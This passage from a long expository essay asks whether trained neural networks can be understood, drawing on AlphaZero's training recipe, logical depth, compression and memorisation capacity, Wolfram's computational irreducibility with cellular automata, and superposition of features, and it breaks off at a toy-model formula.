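AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is at the other extreme. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it was given the rules of a game and no examples of play. Its network started with random weights and played against itself. Before each move, a search simulated 800 continuations, guided by the network's estimates of which moves were promising and who was winning. Training then adjusted the network to predict the move the search ranked highest and the result of the game. For Go, this took 34 hours and 21 million games, after which AlphaZero beat a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 games to 40.

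The size of AlphaZero's chess network can be calculated from its layout. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the network's main body has 19 blocks of two convolutional layers each, which apply the same small filters at every square of the board. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) gives the width of AlphaGo Zero's layers as 256 planes, and AlphaZero kept most of that design. At that width, a layer with 3-by-3 filters has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights, and 38 layers have about 22.4 million. At 32 bits per weight, they take up about 717 million bits, or 90 megabytes.

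The recipe is tiny by comparison because it contains no data. It consists of the rules of Go, the search procedure, the layout of the network, the learning rule, a few settings and a seed. Lillicrap and Kording put it at a few screens of code. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes, which covers the arithmetic routines the code relies on, the recipe is about 900 times shorter than the weights.

DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 chips at once, and small differences in timing probably affected which games reached the learning algorithm when. An exact description of those particular weights would have to record the effects of these differences. But an engineer could make the run repeatable, and there is no reason to think that the resulting network would play worse or be easier to understand. A network can therefore be opaque even when a much shorter description reproduces its weights exactly.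 The opacity of such a network must have some source other than the lack of a short description.

### A short recipe with a long running time

In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), the physicist Charles Bennett explains a measure that distinguishes AlphaZero's recipe from more helpful short descriptions. An object's logical depth is, roughly, the time that a near-shortest program needs to produce it. If the shortest program is the most plausible explanation of how the object arose, its running time corresponds to the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. A deep object has a short program, but no short program produces it quickly. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them at once. The results of a million coin tosses are shallow too, because their shortest program just prints the list it contains.

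Formally, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is itself compressible by at least s bits. For example, a program that contains AlphaZero's weights and prints them finishes almost immediately, but the training recipe is some 716 million bits shorter. The recipe is slow because its 21 million games of Go, with 800 simulations per move, require around 3.4 trillion evaluations of the network if a game lasts about 200 moves. The weights are deep if every fast program for them is far longer than the recipe. This is likely but unproven. Bennett notes that proving an object deep can take exponential effort, and someone might yet find a short program that constructs a strong Go network in a minute.

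Under Bennett's *slow growth law*, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, so depth has to come from long computation or from something already deep. Bennett also imagines a history of the Earth in which a pseudorandom generator replaces every chance event. The organisms in that world would have very short descriptions but would be about as deep as real ones, and biologists would have just as much to explain. AlphaZero's network likewise has a short description but is deep, so the short description doesn't reduce how much there is to explain.

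Depth explains why the recipe helps so little with a particular question. Someone who wants to know why AlphaZero chooses one move over another can follow the recipe through 34 hours of computation on thousands of chips, but they will end up with the same weights they were trying to understand. Whether anyone could shorten such a computation is a question about computational irreducibility.

### The recipe as a kind of understanding

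Lillicrap and Kording nevertheless hold that the recipe, meaning the architecture, loss function and learning rule, is the best understanding of a trained network now available. Students learn it in a course. An engineer who knows it can build variants for new problems and can often find out why training has stalled. Someone who received the weights of an image classifier but didn't know how learning works could do little with them beyond the task the network already performs. For the same reason, Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn.

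They also consider the objection that a network or a brain might have a summary like the temperature of a gas. They reply that the molecules of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry traces of everything since birth. A summary that left out those traces could not reproduce what the brain does in domains where the world has no compact description.

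This reply works for balloons but not for Go, where a page of rules describes the whole world. The recipe also explains a family of networks rather than any one member. DeepMind used almost the same program for chess, shogi and Go, changing little besides the rules. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the resulting networks differ, and that one that has learned chess cannot play Go well. A recipe that is nearly the same for all three can hardly explain how one of them chooses its moves.

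AlphaZero's training recipe counts as a short, exact account of the whole network, but it doesn't explain why the network chooses particular moves. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a better account may be possible, because researchers may one day find an intermediate language in which people could write such networks directly, or future AI systems may understand networks that no human can.

### Removing weights and rounding them

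The recipe gives a poor bound for language models, but engineers have found better ones by compressing trained networks directly, mostly to save memory. The compression is inexact, but the compressed network behaves almost the same as the original on test inputs, so it is an approximate account in the sense of the first section.

Pruning deletes weights, but the description of the pruned network must also record which weights remain. Deleting 19 out of every 20, as in the older result that Søgaard cites, therefore shortens the description by somewhat less than a factor of twenty. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, the 50,000 remaining weights take up 800,000 bits, and their positions need about 286,000 more. The total is about one fifteenth of the original 16 million bits.

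Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Lillicrap and Kording report that by 2019, distillation and similar methods had reduced networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to about 100,000 parameters, and that researchers could not easily go lower at the time. They also note that the smaller networks were no easier to understand than the large ones.

Quantization rounds every weight to one of a smaller set of values. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, and a ternary weight has three (−1, 0 and 1), so it holds at most 1.58 bits. Quantization usually lowers a network's average scores only slightly. To test its effect on stored facts, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained language models from scratch on invented biographies at five levels of precision. They measured how many bits of this information each model retained, as a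 share of what an otherwise identical 16-bit model held.

| Precision of weights | 2.5 million parameters | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| 4-bit | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% |
| 3-bit | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Ternary | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% |

At 25 million parameters, the ternary model's perplexity was only 1.58 times the 16-bit model's, but the ternary model retained about an eleventh as many bits. Average scores can hide a large loss of knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes a similar effect in small language models, which after aggressive rounding still write rare words they can no longer define.

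The percentages in the table partly reflect a flaw in training, so they overstate how much low precision reduces the facts a network can store. Paudel and Sheshappanavar tracked the larger ternary models during training and saw them learn the facts, then abruptly lose most of them once the learning rate had spent too long in a certain range. A different learning-rate schedule raised the amount retained at the end of training 2.7-fold at 25 million parameters and 4.3-fold at 50 million.

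### How many bits a weight holds

For facts that follow no pattern, there is a firm minimum. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) derives it by counting. If a network has W weights of b bits each, the weights have at most 2^(bW) settings. A table that assigns one of V values to each of F keys can take V^F forms. A network design that can store any such table therefore needs

bW ≥ F × log₂ V

Storing one of a thousand possible values for each of a million keys takes about 10 million bits, or some 623,000 16-bit weights. The earlier counting argument for coin tosses also applies to weights, so a cleverer architecture cannot lower this requirement.

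Experiments have measured how close trained networks come to the limit. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated imaginary people and gave each a random birth date (from 67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), major (100), employer (263) and pronoun (2). These details came to 47.6 bits per person, plus a few for the name. They trained language models of many sizes on the biographies and calculated from the models' accuracy how much they must have stored. The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the details of nearly four million people. Rounding the trained models' parameters to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per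 parameter.

Morris and colleagues trained models of between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on meaningless sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every sequence contained exactly 704 bits. As they added sequences, the total amount a model memorised rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so nearly all of the extra 16 bits held none of the data.

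The constant varies with the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues, training models on random labels, and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model, and found 2.00 bits per parameter for one of them. All of these figures are far below 16, though they are lower limits on what the weights could hold, since training may not find the best arrangement.

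Experimenters measure capacity with random content because they can count its bits, but a model that has learned from ordinary text may use much less of that capacity for facts that follow no pattern. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the capacity left for such facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters, because training methods discourage pure memorisation and structured knowledge displaces it. An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li is consistent with this. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times. How much a model can store therefore depends heavily on how often each fact appears in the data, and most facts about the world appear rarely.

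### Small models that match older large ones

Comparing models over time provides another kind of evidence. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) discusses a trend in which the ability developers fit into each parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on common tests. If this held for everything a model does, nine tenths of the older model's parameters would have been unnecessary.

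Li tested whether it holds for facts. The test has 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, and nobody could work out the answers from other knowledge. One example is the year in which a minor museum opened. If the plausible range is 500 years, storing the year takes about 9 bits, and other facts about the museum don't reduce that number. Across 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in its score. Li then estimated how scores on this and other tests had changed over time among models of the same size.

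| Test | Content | Models | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions | 30 | +1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions in many subjects | 25 | +0.82 points |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 30 | +0.58 points |
| Li's test | obscure facts | 93 | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 points |

Models of a given size gain about 24 points a year on the science questions but almost nothing on obscure facts. In a larger comparison of 100 models, Li found an improvement of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and a tenth of what the general trend predicts. Li concludes that skills such as reasoning and following instructions are compressible and that better training keeps fitting them into fewer parameters, whereas facts must simply be stored.

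The table fits both that conclusion and the balloons well, but it does not quite establish a limit. Developers of small models mostly try to improve reasoning, so the lack of progress on museum dates may show only that nobody has tried to pack them more tightly. There seems to be room to do so, since a 16-bit weight holds only 2 to 4 bits of content. Some of the progress on reasoning may also come from models that write out more intermediate steps before they answer. In that case, a longer running time has made the shorter description possible, as in AlphaZero's recipe.

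The small model of 2026 and the large one of 2023 get about the same number of questions right, but they will behave differently on many inputs. Their similar scores put an upper limit on how long a description of the skill has to be, but do not provide a short description of the older network.

### Whether training favours short functions

Since networks can memorise coin tosses, it is puzzling that they usually learn something more general. Part of the answer may be that they are biased towards simple functions. According to a University of Oxford article on the work of Louis and colleagues, this bias has to be strong, because the number of functions with description length K grows roughly as 2^K. Nearly all the functions that agree with a set of training examples are therefore complicated and go wrong on new inputs. Louis and colleagues studied functions that give true or false answers,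 and found that the bias towards a function declines exponentially with its complexity, at just the rate needed to cancel this growth. When they changed the bias slightly by altering the networks, the networks were still biased towards simple functions but generalised much worse.

This bias toward simplicity makes the networks perform badly on most functions, which are complex. Averaged over all functions, they do no better than guessing. They succeed in practice because real data are highly structured. The study concerns small, idealised tasks, and according to the article, simplicity alone cannot explain why some architectures do better than others.

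Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, links simplicity to weight decay, a routine part of training that pulls all weights towards zero. He considers looped transformers, networks that apply the same layers over and over until they decide to stop, with weights that are whole multiples of some fixed smallest value δ. Among all such networks that compute a function f, take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Musat proves that

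smallest sum of squares ÷ δ² ≈ K(f) ÷ log₂ K(f)

with a ratio that approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If K(f) is a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000, so the most economical network has something like 50,000 weights of the smallest non-zero size.

In his proof, Musat turns a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights and their positions. The positions take up most of the space, as they can in a heavily pruned network, and for n weights each position takes about log₂ n bits. He turns a program into a network by encoding the program's bits in which entries of a large weight matrix are non-zero, and adding a small fixed circuit that reads and executes them. Neither conversion adds much length, so the two lengths match.

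Training with weight decay would therefore be a nearly perfect compressor if it found the best possible solution. Musat says the theorem covers only that ideal solution, not how training proceeds. The theorem is also about looped networks, and ordinary networks are not looped. He also looked at whether random weights already favour short programs in his architecture, as in the Oxford result, and the answers were partly negative. In very wide networks with independently drawn weights, either small networks almost never occur or almost none of the networks ever produces an output.

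Both lines of work give reasons to expect a trained network's behaviour to be simpler than the size of its weights suggests, but a full description of that behaviour must still include the arbitrary facts the network has stored. For example, even the simplest function that reproduces a million random birthdays has to contain the information in all of them.

### How much of the size is slack

The measurements allow a rough estimate for the language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, which take up 1.12 trillion bits. Rounding the weights to 8 bits removes half of those bits, apparently with little or no loss of facts. If the capacity is 2 bits per parameter, the weights can hold 140 billion bits of content, or 17.5 gigabytes, which is an eighth of the file. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they can hold 252 billion bits, a little under a quarter of the file. So an approximate description could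 probably do without between three quarters and seven eighths of the file, as long as constants measured on much smaller networks still apply. A description that reproduced every output to the last decimal place might need many of those extra bits.

How far the remaining 140 to 252 billion bits could shrink is much less certain. The part made up of skills has been shrinking year by year, and nobody has found the limit. Patternless facts cannot be compressed for any observer, including the unlimited one, unless the observer already knows them. If they take up as little space as *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* suggests, and "orders of magnitude" means a factor of 100, they come to about 700 million bits, roughly the plain text of 90 long books. If the model has filled its capacity with facts, they take up a few hundred times more.

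Either amount is too much for a person to remember, but a computer can store it easily. The content is like that of a telephone directory, which is long but not mysterious. AlphaZero's network has almost none of this kind of content, yet nobody can say in general how it chooses its moves.

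## Computations that cannot be predicted without being run

AlphaZero's training took 34 hours on thousands of chips, and anyone who wants to get the same weights from the training recipe apparently has to repeat all that work. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many processes are like this. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its result with substantially less work than running it step by step. In 2024 he applied the idea to neural networks and concluded that we should not expect a general explanation of how they work.

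### Rule 30 by hand

Wolfram's usual examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the row above. In the simplest kind, the elementary automata, a new cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Rule 30 is named after its eight assignments, which are 00011110 with black as 1 and white as 0, or 30 in binary. It makes a new cell black when exactly one of two conditions holds: the cell above and to the left is black, or at least one of the other two cells is black.

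From a single black cell, with white on both sides, the rule gives these rows:

| Row | Cells | Centre cell |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 |

The centre cell of row 2, for example, has three black cells above it, so both conditions hold and the cell is white. Working out every cell up to row n takes n² + 2n such steps, which is about a million for row 1,000.

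The centre column of the Rule 30 cellular automaton looks random. In 2019, Wolfram offered $30,000 in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* for answers to three questions about it. One is whether the column ever starts to repeat, which it does not in the first billion rows. Another is whether finding its nth cell requires work that grows at least in proportion to n.

Rule 90 also produces an intricate pattern when started from one black cell, but an observer can work out the color of any cell without running the rule. The rule makes a new cell black when exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black, so only every second cell in a row can be black. If the rows and these cells are numbered from 0, with the cells counted from the left, cell k of row n is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in n. In row 5 (101 in binary), cell 4 (100) is black and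 cell 2 (010) is white. To find a cell in row one million, an observer only has to compare two binary numbers of at most 20 digits, whereas running the rule takes about a trillion cell updates. According to *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023), rule 90 is reducible and rule 30 is "almost certainly" irreducible.

A computation that seems to have no shortcut may have one that nobody has noticed. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that finding the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute it directly, although the work still grows at least in proportion to n.

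### A formal definition

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that it would be too strict to read Wolfram's idea as requiring every route to row n to pass through exactly the same earlier rows. A program could carry a slightly altered copy of each row and correct only the last one. This program would save no work, even though it would never produce the true earlier rows.

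Their definition allows for such detours. Let T(n) be the time the fastest step-by-step simulation takes to reach state n. A program *approximates* the simulation if, on its way to state n, it produces intermediate values r₁, r₂, …, rₙ₋₁ in order, and one fixed decoder can turn each rᵢ into state i in far less time than T(i)/i, the average time per step. A process is irreducible if every program that computes the nth state for every n approximates the simulation.

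Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no program can beat the fastest simulation of an irreducible process by more than a constant factor. By definition, any program that computes the process's states writes usable notes along the way. Inserting the decoder after each note turns the program into a step-by-step simulation and adds very little to its total running time. The original program therefore takes about as long as a simulation, so it cannot be much faster than the fastest one.

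They also tried to define irreducibility through description length and through logical depth, but rejected both. The description length of an automaton's rows can keep growing even when the automaton only adds a black cell at each end, which anyone can predict. Logical depth fails for a process such as the centre column of rule 30, because each of its states is a single bit, and a program that prints one bit is short and fast. Irreducibility comes from requiring a single program to give the right state for every n.

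Irreducibility is a different property from incompressibility. The first billion cells of the centre column have a very short description (an eight-bit rule and a small program to apply it), but computing them by running the rule takes roughly a billion billion steps. The behaviour of the network that stores a million coin tosses has no short description, but finding any one answer takes a single look-up.

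Irreducibility concerns only time, so it does not stop the unlimited observer. A feasible observer can rerun any process that a physical machine has completed and get its result, but cannot get it much sooner. It is also uncertain whether irreducibility is a property of the process itself, since *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work by Reisinger and colleagues in which it seems to depend on how the problem is represented.

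The definition does not strictly apply to a single network with a fixed number of inputs. As Zwirn and Delahaye note, the fastest program for any one finite result just prints it, and the same is true for a finite table of results. To ask whether a network's computation is irreducible, one must consider ever longer inputs or limit the size of the programs compared with it.

### Wolfram's argument about machine learning

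Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (August 2024) replaces neural networks with grids that are simple enough to draw. The grids are made of cells and resemble cellular automata, except that each position can follow either of two rules. In one version, a cell is either the "and" or the "exclusive or" of two cells above it. These choices of rule correspond to a network's weights. To train a grid, Wolfram changed the rule at one random position and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

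This crude method worked surprisingly well. Training one grid to produce a pattern that survives for exactly 30 steps took 1,705 attempted changes, of which 780 were kept. Training another to approximate a simple mathematical function took 50,000 attempted changes. The finished grids looked random, and Wolfram could not identify a mechanism in most of them. They seemed to him to contain complicated behaviour that "just happens" to give the right result.

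His argument is roughly that even very simple programs produce an enormous variety of complicated behaviour, most of it irreducible. Training selects whatever behaviour fits the task, so trained networks use irreducible processes. One can follow every step of an irreducible process, but no shorter account explains why the steps lead to the result. Training a network to be understandable would confine it to reducible processes, and it would lose much of its power.

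The policy writer Dean Ball took up the argument soon afterwards in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He compares networks with markets and other orders that nobody designed. US senators had suggested that opaque AI systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. Ball replies that rules that require perfect explanations are unlikely to age well, because more powerful networks may be harder to interpret. But he expects engineers to make networks fairly, perhaps very, predictable. Cheng mentions Wolfram's argument as a similar intuition but relies instead on the comparison with expert systems.

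### How many steps a network takes

The claim that networks use irreducible processes is easiest to check for a single forward pass, because the number of layers is fixed. A network with 80 layers does 80 rounds of computation, however long its input. Running rule 30 for 80 rows takes 6,560 cell updates, which a person could do in under two hours at one update a second. One layer of a large network may involve billions of operations, but most of them run in parallel and don't depend on each other's results.

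Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They assume that a transformer reading n tokens stores each number with a precision proportional to log n bits. They then show how to imitate it with a circuit of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. For a transformer with d layers, this depth is

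3 + (9 + 2a) × d

where a is the depth of a circuit that adds up n numbers. Since a is a constant, the depth does not grow with the length of the input. With 80 layers it is 723 + 160a, whether the input is a sentence or a book. The number of gates does grow, but only polynomially.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits like these can solve. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) explains that, as a result, no such transformer can solve a problem outside TC⁰ in one forward pass for inputs of every length. Long step-by-step simulations are probably outside TC⁰. For example, rule 110, another elementary automaton, can imitate any computer, and predicting its state after n steps is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that some of those problems are outside TC⁰.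 If so, no transformer of this kind can predict rule 110 for every n in one forward pass.

A network can carry out long chains of dependent steps when its output is fed back in as input. A language model that writes out its reasoning reads each token it has produced before choosing the next. If the model has 80 layers and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the last token can depend on 800,000 successive layer computations. Recurrent networks and looped transformers, such as those in Musat's theorem, also repeat their layers, but they need not write anything between repetitions, so an observer may have only activations to examine instead of written reasoning.

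Training is more likely to be computationally irreducible than a forward pass because it is a very long chain of dependent steps. Perhaps nobody could have worked out AlphaZero's exact weights with much less computation than DeepMind used. But that would only make the weights hard to predict before training, and anyone studying how the finished network chooses a move already has them.

A forward pass can be hard to understand even though its depth is limited. A shallow network can be too wide for a person to follow. The coin-toss network has only one hidden layer, and its behaviour has no short description.

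### Coarse descriptions of complicated processes

Much of physics relies on summaries such as temperature and pressure, and it would not work if irreducible processes had no explanatory summary. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for similar summaries in cellular automata by trying to find a coarser description of each of the 256 elementary rules.

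In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld divided an automaton's cells into blocks of N and looked for a way to turn each block into a single coarse cell, with the coarse cells following a rule of their own. Running the original automaton for N steps and then converting the blocks had to give the same result as converting the blocks first and running the coarse automaton for one step. They required this to hold exactly for every possible starting row because, they explain, approximate solutions are difficult to find in systems made of discrete cells.

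Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some with apparently random behaviour. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents with left and right or black and white exchanged. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they failed on these rules only because they lacked the computing power to try larger blocks. Their search had stopped at blocks of four cells. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched all pairs of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 more cases in which one elementary rule is a coarse description of another, all using blocks of five or six cells.

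Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random but has a simple coarse description. The rule makes a new cell black when the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and made a coarse cell black only when all three cells in its block were black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only when all three cells above it are black.

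This works because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in the row above, as a check of the possible combinations shows. A long black stretch therefore loses exactly one cell at each end in every step, whatever happens around it. If it starts with 3,001 cells, it has 1,001 after 1,000 steps. An observer who knows this can predict and explain what happens to every large black region with one subtraction, but still has no shortcut for the small-scale detail.

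Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so it may not be a true counterexample to Wolfram's premise. Israeli and Goldenfeld believe that rule 110's ability to imitate any computer proves that it is irreducible. That ability means that no algorithm can answer every question about what rule 110 eventually does, but it does not settle whether some program can reach row n faster than the rule itself, which Zwirn and Delahaye list as an open question. The simplest coarse description of rule 110 reveals little about it. It marks blocks with the sequence 01010 as black and all others as white, and because that sequence never appears after the starting row, the coarse picture is white from then on.

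An automaton by Albert and Culik has 14 possible states per cell and can imitate any computer. Its definition leaves parts of the rule open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in so that a cell keeps its state, they found a coarse version with four states in which nothing ever changes. This version tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original and ignores everything else.

Even rule 30 has regularities. Diagonal lines on its left side become periodic, and according to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, the number of black cells in row n stays very close to n. We therefore know that row one million has roughly a million black cells without computing the row. The search for exact coarse descriptions could not have found this law because it is only approximate.

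Wolfram writes that every irreducible process contains "pockets of computational reducibility", and that the laws of nature are among them. He doubts whether the pockets in a neural network have anything to do with what people want to know. This doubt is reasonable, because the smooth curves that show a network's error falling during training are one such pocket, and they do not explain why the network refused someone a loan.

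If irreducible processes can have useful summaries, irreducibility alone does not show that a particular network lacks one. Researchers have to look for one, and what they find will depend partly on their interests. Israeli and Goldenfeld often found several coarse descriptions of the same automaton, and an observer can choose among these even though the automaton determines which ones are valid.

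### Predicting an output and explaining it

The premise that an irreducible process has no explanation may also rest on treating understanding as a kind of prediction. Zwirn and Delahaye openly treat understanding a phenomenon as predicting its final state from its initial conditions, or at least anticipating it intuitively. They therefore suggest that there might be no way to understand consciousness if the process leading to it from neurons is irreducible.

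However, prediction and understanding can each occur without the other. Anyone who has a network's weights can predict its output perfectly by running it, without gaining an explanation of that output. A person who fully understands long multiplication, including why each step is right, still has to work through the steps to find the product of two 50-digit numbers.

Pruned and distilled networks give approximately the same outputs as the originals with far less computation. This is some evidence that the original forward pass is not irreducible, since nobody could get the result of an irreducible computation with much less work. But the distilled networks, at least, are no easier to understand than the originals.

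Someone who agrees with Wolfram might say that understanding a process requires only a rough sense of what it will do. This is close to what Stein and Raidl call "pragmatic" understanding. Irreducibility would rule out this kind of understanding if even the broad consequences could not be predicted without running the process. But broad consequences can be predictable even when the details are not, as the count of black cells in rule 30 seems to illustrate.

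The lack of a shortcut also makes little difference to questions about a single output, since two forward passes are enough to test the effect of one change to the input.

### Whether understandable systems have to be weaker

Some of Wolfram's own experiments count against the claim that training for intelligibility makes a system less powerful. In one, he trained a grid to produce a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps. He notes that putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place is an easy solution. Random changes normally lead to an obscure solution instead, but the easy one works just as well.

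The search method also matters. Wolfram tried checking every possible change at each step and making the best one. When he started from a uniform grid and searched for a pattern with a given lifetime, this method produced what he calls a very "mechanical" solution. On the harder task of learning a mathematical function, it nearly always got stuck, whereas random changes succeeded. So there may be a trade-off between finding a clear solution and finding any solution, but it depends on the task and the training method.

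Wolfram also built grids by ordinary engineering to compute the functions behind rules 30 and 110. One can see how these grids work with the help of a diagram, but they are considerably larger than the smallest possible grids and the ones he found by random changes. Needing a larger network to make it intelligible may be a serious problem when the network already fills a data centre, but it is different from an intelligible network being unable to do the task.

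Wolfram writes that machine learning succeeds at "human-like tasks" but usually fails when the task itself is irreducible, because a network that is only roughly right will not get every step correct. A further difficulty is that if human-like tasks do not require irreducible computation, it is unclear why networks would be worse at them without it. Wolfram concedes that reducible methods might have been enough, but replies that even on very simple tasks, training ends up using processes that we can expect to be irreducible.

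The evidence for this is mostly that the grids look complicated, which is far from a proof. It also comes from small systems that Wolfram trained mainly by making random changes. If he is right, the result applies to the solutions this kind of training tends to find, and other methods might find clearer ones.

### What mathematicians can prove

Some computations are known to have no shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem, a basic result of complexity theory, shows that a computer can compute some functions in about n² log² n steps but not in n² steps.

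The proof numbers all possible programs and constructs a function that differs from the output of every fast program on some input. For an input of length n that contains a program's number, the function's value is "no" if that program outputs "yes" on the same input within n² steps, and "yes" otherwise. No program that always finishes within n² steps can compute this function, because it would give the wrong answer on an input containing its own number. A slightly slower program can compute it, since the only extra time it needs is for simulating other programs.

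This function was designed only to give different outputs from faster programs, and it is much harder to prove anything similar about a process studied for other reasons. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) reports that rule 110 had not yet been shown to be irreducible under the formal definition, and neither had Langton's ant, a simulated ant that walks around a grid and changes the colour of the squares it visits.

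Zwirn and Delahaye list two plausible candidates, the powers of 2 written in decimal and the sequence of prime numbers, that have shortcuts and so are not irreducible by their own definition. One can reach 2¹⁰²⁴ by squaring ten times (2, 4, 16, 256 and so on) instead of doubling more than a thousand times, and with fast multiplication the saving grows without limit for higher powers. Mathematicians can also count the primes below a large number without listing them, which gives a faster way to find the nth prime.

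Proving that a particular trained network cannot be predicted without being run would require showing that no substantially smaller computation gives the same outputs. Nobody has shown this for any large network in use. General limits on how efficiently an arithmetic operation can be done do not prove it, even for networks that rely heavily on that operation.

Matrix multiplication is a good example because it takes up most of a network's running time. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. Faster methods exist, but any method needs at least about n² operations, because it has to read all 2n² numbers in the two matrices, any of which can affect the answer.

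This minimum applies to methods that work on every pair of matrices. A trained network always uses the same weights, and these may have a structure that allows fewer operations. If most weights are 0, one can skip them. In the "exclusive or" network from the first section, units A and B both give each input a weight of 1, so a single addition serves both units and no multiplication is necessary. One cannot tell from the minimum for arbitrary matrices whether a large network's weights allow similar reductions, because that depends on the particular weights.

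## Concepts spread over shared neurons

In the "exclusive or" network, hidden unit A counts the ones and hidden unit B detects a pair of ones. Many units in large networks seem to have several jobs each. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. If concepts are spread over many neurons that also serve other concepts, it can seem that no part of the network means anything by itself, and that no observer could explain the network part by part.

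### Shared neurons and crowded directions

In a *distributed representation*, a network encodes a concept as a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. A layer's activations define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". It often corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

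A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If two features with strengths x and y each start with their own neuron, and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons' activations become 0.71(x − y) and 0.71(x + y). Each neuron now responds to both features. But the two directions are still at right angles, and adding or subtracting the activations, then rescaling, recovers x and y exactly.

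*Superposition* is the representation of more features than there are neurons. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can come from a rotation. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise from random starting weights, in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation even for the classic polysemantic neurons in image models.

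### Five features in two dimensions

The standard demonstration that networks can learn superposition comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a small network to squeeze a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

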